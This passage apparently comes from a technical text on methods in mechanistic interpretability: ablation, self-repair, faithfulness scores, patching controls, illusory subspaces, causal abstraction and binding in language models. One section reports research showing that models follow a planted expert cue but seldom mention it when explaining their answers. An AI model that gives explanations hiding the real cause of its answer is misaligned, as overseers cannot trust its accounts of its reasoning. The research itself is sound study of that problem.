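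The researchers compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input they might need. After an attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more, and late multi-layer perceptrons that normally reduce the predicted token's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit value.

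Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

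Rescaling, rather than backup components, possibly accounted for 30% of the apparent compensation after a head is removed. Before computing logits, a model rescales its final activation to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small model, zero ablation could even raise the right token's logit, although the head had been contributing to the right answer.

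Researchers disagree about what the remaining compensation is. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main heads are missing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are *counterweights*, which oppose the main signal all the time and oppose it less when it weakens. In their account, a component's contribution E to the right answer follows a straight line as the dose λ of the main signal changes:

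E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the main signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A component that switches on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise abruptly.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a gradual response, though the team acknowledges another smooth curve might fit as well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect object task followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

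The two descriptions are more similar than they sound. In the formula, a component whose own part is 2 and whose γ is −2 contributes nothing at full dose, so it looks dormant in the intact model. At a dose of 0 it contributes 2, which seems new, but the component was already responding to the main signal in the intact model.

On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of ablating each remaining component twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank components by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, while the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. This advantage is partly due to how Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backups, which was by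 their influence after removing the same three heads. More persuasively, adding the heads found this way to the circuit made it behave more like the full model under further ablations, reducing the average discrepancy from 0.47 to 0.24.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

To check a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour survives. The result is its *faithfulness*:

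faithfulness = LD of the circuit alone / LD of the full model × 100%

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the indirect object circuit. They also tested its *completeness*, because a circuit containing only one side of an OR gate could score 100%. A complete circuit should still perform like the full model after the same heads are removed from both. Random removals caused little discrepancy. But when the team searched for the worst sets of heads to remove, the gap in logit difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original value, so the circuit was missing something that the model could use.

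Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, then showed that the 87% itself depended on the method. The original test replaced the outputs of heads with averages, and treated a head as part of the circuit only at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
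|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from other prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate the other heads at every token, ignoring positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

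Wang and colleagues described a set of connections, so ablating connections at specified positions is the version that best matches their claim. Its score of over 100% is troubling, because it means that the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

A two-prompt example explains the last row of the table. If the full model's logit differences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the averages are equal, so faithfulness is 100%. Calculating faithfulness for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither the 100% nor the 137.5% shows that the circuit is wrong about both prompts. In the real data, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

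To find out whether one of these methods was correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny models compiled from known programs, so the true mechanisms were known. One model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about token positions. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Both results are right, but for different claims. The connection belongs in the circuit if the claim includes how the model determines position, but not if the claim takes position as given.

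Patching between prompts of the same length and layout therefore cannot reveal a component that supplies only positional information. To study position-dependent behaviour, researchers need a pair of prompts that differ in position, as in the test on the heads that detect a repeated name.

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablations exactly and to match them to the claim, so a circuit defined by connections should be tested by ablating connections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations. Gong and colleagues suggest retesting the remaining components after removing the main ones, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest replacing all-or-nothing ablation with interventions of several strengths within the natural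 range.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its place in a line

The Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) combines observation and intervention to examine how Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

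The team first gathered observational evidence. After the first layers, a linear probe predicted the number of characters in the line, explaining 98.5% of the variation. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, and capturing 95% of the curve's variation takes six dimensions. Ten learned features each respond to a different range of counts along this curve. The team also found attention heads whose weights line up the current count with a slightly larger line width, so these heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

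None of this shows that the count affects the output, so the team altered the count in two ways. First, they zeroed the part of one early layer's activation that contains the count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed a random part of the same size. The next section examines this type of control.

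The second intervention was more precise. In one prompt, the line has 42 characters and a limit of 50, and the next word would be "aluminum". With its space and full stop it needs ten characters, so the model predicts a line break. The team replaced the count of 42 with another count c by subtracting one average activation and adding another:

new activation = original − average for 42 + average for c

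This is steering along the curve of averages. The team made the change in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. The model's prediction of a line break changed as they varied c, and altering only the six dimensions was enough to change it. Altering a later part of the activation that contains the number of characters remaining gave similar results.

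The team also changed the prompt by inserting "@@". Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in computer code they may attend to "@@", which can mark a new starting point. The insertion drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. Across all the insertions, those that drew more attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more. This last pattern is a correlation, because the team changed the text and did not change the attention directly.

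The interventions are strong evidence that the model uses an internal character count to decide on line breaks. The evidence for how it computes the count, however, comes mainly from the heads' weights and projections of their outputs, which show several heads each contributing part of the curve. The team made the precise changes to the count on a single prompt, and leaves open how the model combines earlier lines into one estimate of their width.

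### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that if an intervention shows where a model stores a fact, changing that place is the best way to change what the model outputs. The tests used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a form of patching. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the clean outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

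Across 652 facts, editing a fact worked no better at the layers where tracing had located it. At layer 6, where these edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

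ROME's edits scored an average of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Because nearly all edits succeeded, there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

They also made the editing task more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the *correct* answer despite noise on the subject. Editing success was now related to the tracing effect, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

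The study refutes the inference that if a layer carries a fact, it is the best layer to edit, but it does not show that tracing located the facts wrongly. Tracing restores an activation to test whether the old answer returns, whereas editing changes weights so that the model gives a new answer. A change at one layer can override information that comes from another. Hase and colleagues still call causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information, though Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with swapped subjects gives a separate reason to doubt how precisely it does so.

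The result does weaken a common argument for localisation, in which researchers edit the place where they think a model stores something and show that the output changes. If edits at almost any layer have the same effect, a successful edit at the predicted layer is not evidence for that layer over the others. The test is informative only if researchers also make the same edit elsewhere and find that it works less well.

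## Checking that the effect comes from the named cause

An intervention can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the variable the researchers named. Almost any large change to an activation disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone may shift its answers. Researchers therefore need matched controls, such as making the same edit somewhere else. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, compared removing the character count with removing a random part of the same size.

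The *specificity* of an intervention is what remains after subtracting the control:

specificity = effect of the target intervention − effect of the matched control

Suppose researchers erase a direction that they believe encodes "second clause", and the logit difference falls by 2.0. Erasing a control direction lowers it by 1.5. The specificity is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so at most a quarter of the original effect is due to the clause.

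In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes that a control should match the target in everything else that might produce the effect, but carry no information about the variable being studied. A perfect match is rarely possible, so researchers should also measure and report any remaining differences.

### A cue that models follow but rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh applied this standard to explanations that models give for their earlier answers, asking whether the computation behind such an explanation uses whatever caused the answer or only produces a plausible reason.

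Eftekharizadeh created a known cause by adding a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions, saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was (X), which was always a wrong option. Three models chose X 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue than without it. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations mentioned the cue as a reason in 1.75% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.43% for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.43% for Qwen3-8B.

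A model might still use the cue in writing the explanation but not mention it, so the text alone can't show whether the cue was used. In the experiments on the models' internals, the answer to be explained is always X, while the cue names either X or another wrong option, X′. Eftekharizadeh measures how far an intervention moves the prediction for the explanation's first word towards what it would be with the other cue. A score of 1 means the intervention moves the prediction as far as rewriting the cue does.

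### Attribution, transport and recoverability

Researchers often cite three kinds of evidence that a model uses a variable, and each needs a different control.

*Attribution* means finding that a few components account for most of an effect, but some components matter for producing any fluent text. To check for this, Eftekharizadeh compared the highest-ranked components with random ones of the same kind in the same layers. The highest-ranked components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random ones, but on a separate set of questions the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2. Eftekharizadeh did not match the random components for general importance, so even a pass would not have fully ruled out that the highest-ranked components simply matter for any fluent text.

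*Transport* means patching activations from the run that produces the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the prediction by 0.194 when the activations came from a run with the original cue, which looks like a substantial effect. But activations from a run with the other cue moved it by 0.189. We can split these figures into a part that is the same for both cues and a part that depends on the cue:

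generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

Almost all of the effect occurred regardless of which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh traced it to patching by token number, which had misaligned the prompts and put activations from the cue sentence onto words of the question. Once this was corrected by using a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Anyone who studies position by patching between prompts of different lengths risks the same mistake.

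Eftekharizadeh stopped working on attribution and transport during development, and the transport test used only 40 questions in one model. The main test was for *recoverability*, meaning that researchers can find a direction in the activations from which to read the variable. Eftekharizadeh estimated how each answer option, when named in the cue, shifts an early-layer activation at the last token of the question. The difference between two of these estimates gives a direction v from X to X′. On new questions, these directions explained 94% to 97% of the variance in how the activation changed with the cue.

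Eftekharizadeh then intervened in two ways. Erasing removes the part of the activation h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Swapping replaces that part with its value from the run where the cue names X′. Each intervention had two control directions. One was random, but drawn so that it varied like real activations. Eftekharizadeh fitted the other with the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which options each pair of cues named.

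Eftekharizadeh set three criteria for an effect to pass before looking at the test data. The effect's 95% interval had to exclude zero. The control's effect had to be within 0.10 of zero. The control also had to reproduce less than half of the effect, with the whole interval for that share below one half.

| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of swapping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) | Fails; no effect detected |
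| Qwen3-8B | −0.00001 (−0.00015 to 0.00013) | 0.00012 (0.00001 to 0.00022) | Fails; the swap has a detectable but tiny effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) | Fails; the scrambled direction reproduces most of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B, added later | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.00047 (0.00020 to 0.00075) | Passes on swapping only |

### What scrambled labels exposed

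The largest effect, 0.0028, came from erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B, but how specific it appears depends heavily on the control. Erasing the scrambled direction had an average effect of 0.0019, which leaves a specificity of only 0.0009. Across three random seeds, the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, with edits of similar size. Erasing the random direction had an average effect of −0.0007, which gives a specificity of 0.0028 + 0.0007 = 0.0035. With that control alone, the result looks like good evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

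A random direction reflects all the ways activations vary, including with the topic and wording of the question. The scrambled direction is still built from the changes that occur when the cue changes. Scrambling breaks only the link between each change and its options. If erasing almost any combination of those changes moves the prediction, the scrambled control will show this, but the random one probably won't.

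However, this control may be stricter than it sounds. Since the option directions explain about 95% of the changes, any direction built from those changes is mostly a blend of real option directions. Erasing the scrambled direction may therefore remove some information about the cue, so part of the effect it reproduces may be a real effect of the cue. The original direction also had a larger effect than the scrambled one in all three seeds, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them. The result fails the 50% threshold, but it doesn't show that the cue-specific part is zero.

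### A pass with unequal edits

The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, follows the cue less often, with a shift of 29.7 percentage points. The cue is still almost as easy to detect in its activations as in those of the larger Llama. The model passed the swapping test in all three seeds. The scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of the effect, and the random direction 1% to 4%.

The swaps were not the same size, though. Every direction in the study has length 1, but the size of a swap depends on how much the two runs differ along that direction. The typical swap along the cue direction was about three times as large as along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as along the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the swap, correcting for this would raise the scrambled direction's share from about a fifth to about a half, close to the limit for a pass. The imbalance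 is hard to avoid because the cue direction is fitted to the same difference that a swap inserts.

Another problem, in all four models, is that changing the cue from X to X′ changes both which option the expert favours and whether the expert agrees with the answer being explained. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without adjusting the criterion afterwards, and treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim.

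When a control fails, Eftekharizadeh's rule is to conclude only that the claim is "not established". The experiments on directions edited one token in an early layer, chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. But the cue sentence stayed in the prompt, so attention heads could still copy from it while the model produced the explanation. A model that relied heavily on the cue could therefore have shown almost no effect.

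### How a patch can create a signal

Eftekharizadeh's study fitted its directions to activations. Other methods search for a direction that changes the output when patched. *Distributed alignment search*, for example, trains a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as if the variable had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use.

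A toy network takes a number x and computes three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it returns x. The first number is *disconnected*, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is *dormant*, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

The first two numbers are (1, 0) for an input of 1 and (5, 0) for an input of 5. We can patch from the second run into the first along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers increase equally. The patched pair takes its sum, 5, from the second run and keeps its difference, 1, from the first, so it must be (3, 2). The third number is still 1, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

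The diagonal patch changes the output by turning a difference in the disconnected number into a value for the dormant one, which never happens when the network runs normally. Replacing both numbers completely gives (5, 0) and leaves the output at 1, even though the diagonal patch seems to carry the input from one run to the other.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They trained two directions to carry the signal about name position. One was in the activation after layer 8, before the name movers use the signal. The other was inside layer 8's multi-layer perceptron, which earlier work had not found to matter. The perceptron computes 3,072 internal numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions inside it can't affect anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.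 Values over 100% mean the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the team patched | Inside the perceptron | Activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

For the activation after layer 8, the "later components" are the three name movers. The direction found in that activation still works without the part they ignore. Inside the perceptron, removing the ignored part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model give the right answer. The team even found an effective direction after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers, so training cannot have put the signal there.

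The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact at almost any layer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits with an intervention along a single direction. The intervention stopped working when they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on later layers.

### The reply and what remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations often vary in directions that later components ignore, so a good direction may include some of this variation. They see the effect as a fact about the geometry of the network.

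Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject a direction everyone accepts. In the toy network, the third number carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't. They say that patching along only the first part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even this direction as illusory. But patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the first part has a length of about 0.45. Patching with the vector rescaled to length 1 raises the output to 5, so the direction passes the test.

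Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction inside the perceptron changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A 50% drop in the logit difference may mean little, since it could correspond to a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also point out that the experiment on facts trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may have learned only to produce that answer.

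The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found that the perceptron carries hardly any information about name position, while a direction in the activation after layer 8 changed the answer in about 70% of cases. Makelov and colleagues accept that choosing different axes for the toy network makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that components such as perceptrons are the right units of explanation. The main warning is that training a direction until the output changes is not evidence that the model uses it, and this holds whatever the direction is called.

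*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, and in the toy network the sum is exact. Patching along one diagonal adds 4 to the output and patching along the other subtracts 4, so patching the whole two-number activation changes nothing. A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

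The possible excess can be large. At the final activation, suppose that the average change between runs makes an angle θ with the one direction that the output reads. To a first approximation, the best single direction then has

largest effect / effect of the whole activation = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 60 degrees the ratio is 1.5, and at 80 degrees it is about 3.4. In one example with Qwen2.5-0.5B and film reviews, distributed alignment search found a direction with three times the effect of the whole activation. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by changing only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching that of the whole activation.

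By this standard, the 140.7% reached by even the better direction in GPT-2 small doesn't count in its favor, because the whole activation reaches 123.6%. However, the comparison is inconclusive if a layer really contains two signals that cancel, since patching the whole layer will then show no effect. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, but they don't rule it out.

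### Assumptions behind a causal reading

Controls test some of the conditions that a causal claim requires, and researchers have to assume the rest. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three such conditions for activation patching:

- The proposed components include every route by which the model produces the behaviour. Backup heads violate this.
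- The patch does not open a route that is normally inactive, as the diagonal patch does in the toy network.
- The score measures the behaviour that the claim is about. The dispute over the logit difference and the share of changed answers is partly about this.

These are *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which an experimental result supports one causal conclusion and not another. Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows that we must also assume the two prompts differ only in the named variable. A high faithfulness or patching score does not show that these assumptions hold, because a patch that activates a dormant pathway can also score well.

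Lin and Liu propose that papers follow a practice from econometrics. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. A numbered section should then list the assumptions and the evidence for each. For every core assumption, researchers should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

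Lin and Liu examined ten works on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Makelov and colleagues, to show that current papers don't do this. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The two that separated them were both mainly about how such methods fail.

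Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person graded them all. Lin and Liu then had two people independently grade 30 papers. Again, neither grader found a section on assumptions. Depending on how disagreements were settled, 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an assumption. The table gives the raw agreement between the graders and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

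| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it substitute a score for an assumption? | 77% | 0.43 |

The larger audit is weaker evidence than the smaller one on the main point. Its graders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the result of zero out of 30 was almost certain in advance. The smaller audit's grader did search the main text, but a deliberately chosen sample of ten papers can't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu acknowledge these limits and say their case rests on logic, since a causal conclusion always depends on assumptions, whether or not a paper states them.

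### The order in which to ask for controls

A reviewer can save work by starting with the questions whose answers decide whether later controls would mean anything.

1. What differs between the two prompts? If two variables always change together, no later control can separate them.
2. Does the effect appear on prompts that the researchers did not use to choose the layer, component or direction? If not, there is no effect for a control to explain.
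3. For a learned direction, what happens when the researchers patch the whole activation at the same place? They should not count any excess over this as evidence about the model.
4. How large was each edit, and what does a random edit of the same size do? For components, the comparison should use others from the same layer that matter about as much for ordinary text.
5. What happens when the researchers scramble the labels and repeat the fitting, or patch from a run in which the variable has a different value? This separates the variable from the procedure, provided that the edits are again of similar size.
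6. Does the method still find an effective direction when the component has random weights? Méloux and colleagues suggest randomising a single block when the question is whether that block learned the signal.
7. Which other routes could produce the same output, and have the researchers tested at least one? This usually takes the most work, because it may require removing several components together or searching for backups.

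## Choosing between rival mechanisms for retrieval by position

Good controls can show that an activation carries information the model uses to answer, but they may not show what that information is. Suppose researchers save the final activation from a run on "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves jam?" They insert it into a run on the same two clauses followed by "Who loves pie?", and the output changes from "Ann" to "Pete". The activation may have carried the position "first clause", the word "jam" or a pointer to the name "Pete". All three would produce "Pete", so the experiment can't distinguish between them, even if it is repeated on 10,000 prompts of the same design.

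An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence fits that explanation and no rival. Méloux and colleagues, in their paper on the dead salmon, take the formal definition from statistics. If θ and θ′ are two explanations, and P(θ) is the pattern of results that θ predicts, identifiability requires that

θ ≠ θ′ implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

The experiment above fails this condition because three explanations all predict the same result. Explanations that fit the same data can still predict very different results on new inputs, so the choice between them matters when anyone applies one to those inputs.

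### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to test almost every candidate explanation.

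They began with the method of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. Of all the sub-networks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also started with an algorithm and looked for its place in the network. For each of two XOR algorithms, they searched for groups of neurons that behaved under patching exactly as the algorithm's variables should. They found such groups for both algorithms, with 159 different mappings in total.

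As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit method. Choosing the simplest explanations still did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

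XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. A language model has to handle vastly more inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

Evidence from language models is mixed. For example, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative groups also sufficient for the answer were common when the model was unsure, and less common when it was confident.

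In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must output D after a second A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, even when the team repeated the extraction with equally common tokens. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

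Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their method on small models trained to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. Counting circuits may therefore exaggerate the number of mechanisms, because different sets of connections can carry out the same computation. This does not help with the question about Ann and the pie, because retrieval by position, by word and by pointer are different computations that give different answers on other prompts.

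### What causal abstraction can fit

Much of this work relies on the idea of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, so that intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

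τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and τ is the map. Distributed alignment search, the method at the centre of the dispute over "illusory" directions, uses training to search for such a map.

The definition sets no limit on how complicated the map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for the patching interventions researchers use in practice. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

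We can see why from the second and third conditions, which concern lost information and reachable outputs. A flexible enough map can recover the whole input from an activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and return a new activation that produces that output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network, much as a powerful probe can compute a label itself.

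The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On indirect object identification, a flexible map matched an algorithm to Pythia models with random weights, and up to 100% of interventions had the predicted effect. The map also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

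One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly as the model's own performance improved. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) weakens the reply further. In its experiments, some linear maps reproduced the variable researchers were looking for by connecting causally unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

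Another reply is to test the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names, and it failed on another set. They therefore describe the perfect match in the theorem as an extreme form of overfitting. Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement an algorithm, also argue that researchers should use generalisation and prediction to decide which maps to allow.

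A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and Wu and colleagues used a similar argument to defend distributed alignment search. But when rival explanations predict different behaviour on inputs that matter to the user, researchers still have to choose between them by finding those inputs and testing the model on them.

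### The case for position rested on short lists

Researchers use the term *binding* for how a model connects two items, such as a name with a food or an object with a box. According to the review in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), researchers first proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same tag, and later work identified that tag with the pair's place in the list. This second account is the positional mechanism.

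Interventions supported this account, but on a narrow range of prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the studies in which position described the models' behaviour well used lists of two or three pairs and asked only about the last item in a pair. Two other studies, including the shifted-box study *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used lists of seven. Both found a positional mechanism, but position alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

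A list of two items has no middle, so it cannot show whether retrieval by position still works in the middle of a list. Some tests still use lists this short. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests the tags in prompts with only two pairs, by steering from one pair's average activation to the other's. This can show that a tag affects the answer, but not whether a model could distinguish 20 tags.

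### Three hypotheses and four possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three hypotheses about what the final activation carries just before the model retrieves the answer:

- The *positional* mechanism carries the number of the clause.
- The *lexical* mechanism carries the word in the question, such as "pie", and retrieves whatever the text pairs with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism carries a pointer to the answer, such as "Ann", and uses it to find that word in the text.

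The reflexive mechanism requires the model to find the right pointer first, but this extra step makes sense because these models process text only from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the activation at "Ann" cannot contain anything about "pie", which comes later, so a search for a name marked "pie" would fail, but the activation at "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann". When the question mentions "pie", the model can copy that pointer to the final token and use it to retrieve the name.

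To distinguish the hypotheses, the team wrote pairs of prompts that use the same words in different arrangements. In one pair, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", and the model should answer "tea". The second prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The team ran the model on the second prompt and patched the final activation into the run on the original prompt.

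| If the patched activation carries | The model should output |
|---|---|
| The position, "second clause" | jam |
| The word in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

Each hypothesis now predicts a different word, and a patch with no effect would produce yet another. With two identical lists, as in the example about Pete, the position, word and pointer hypotheses would all have predicted the same word.

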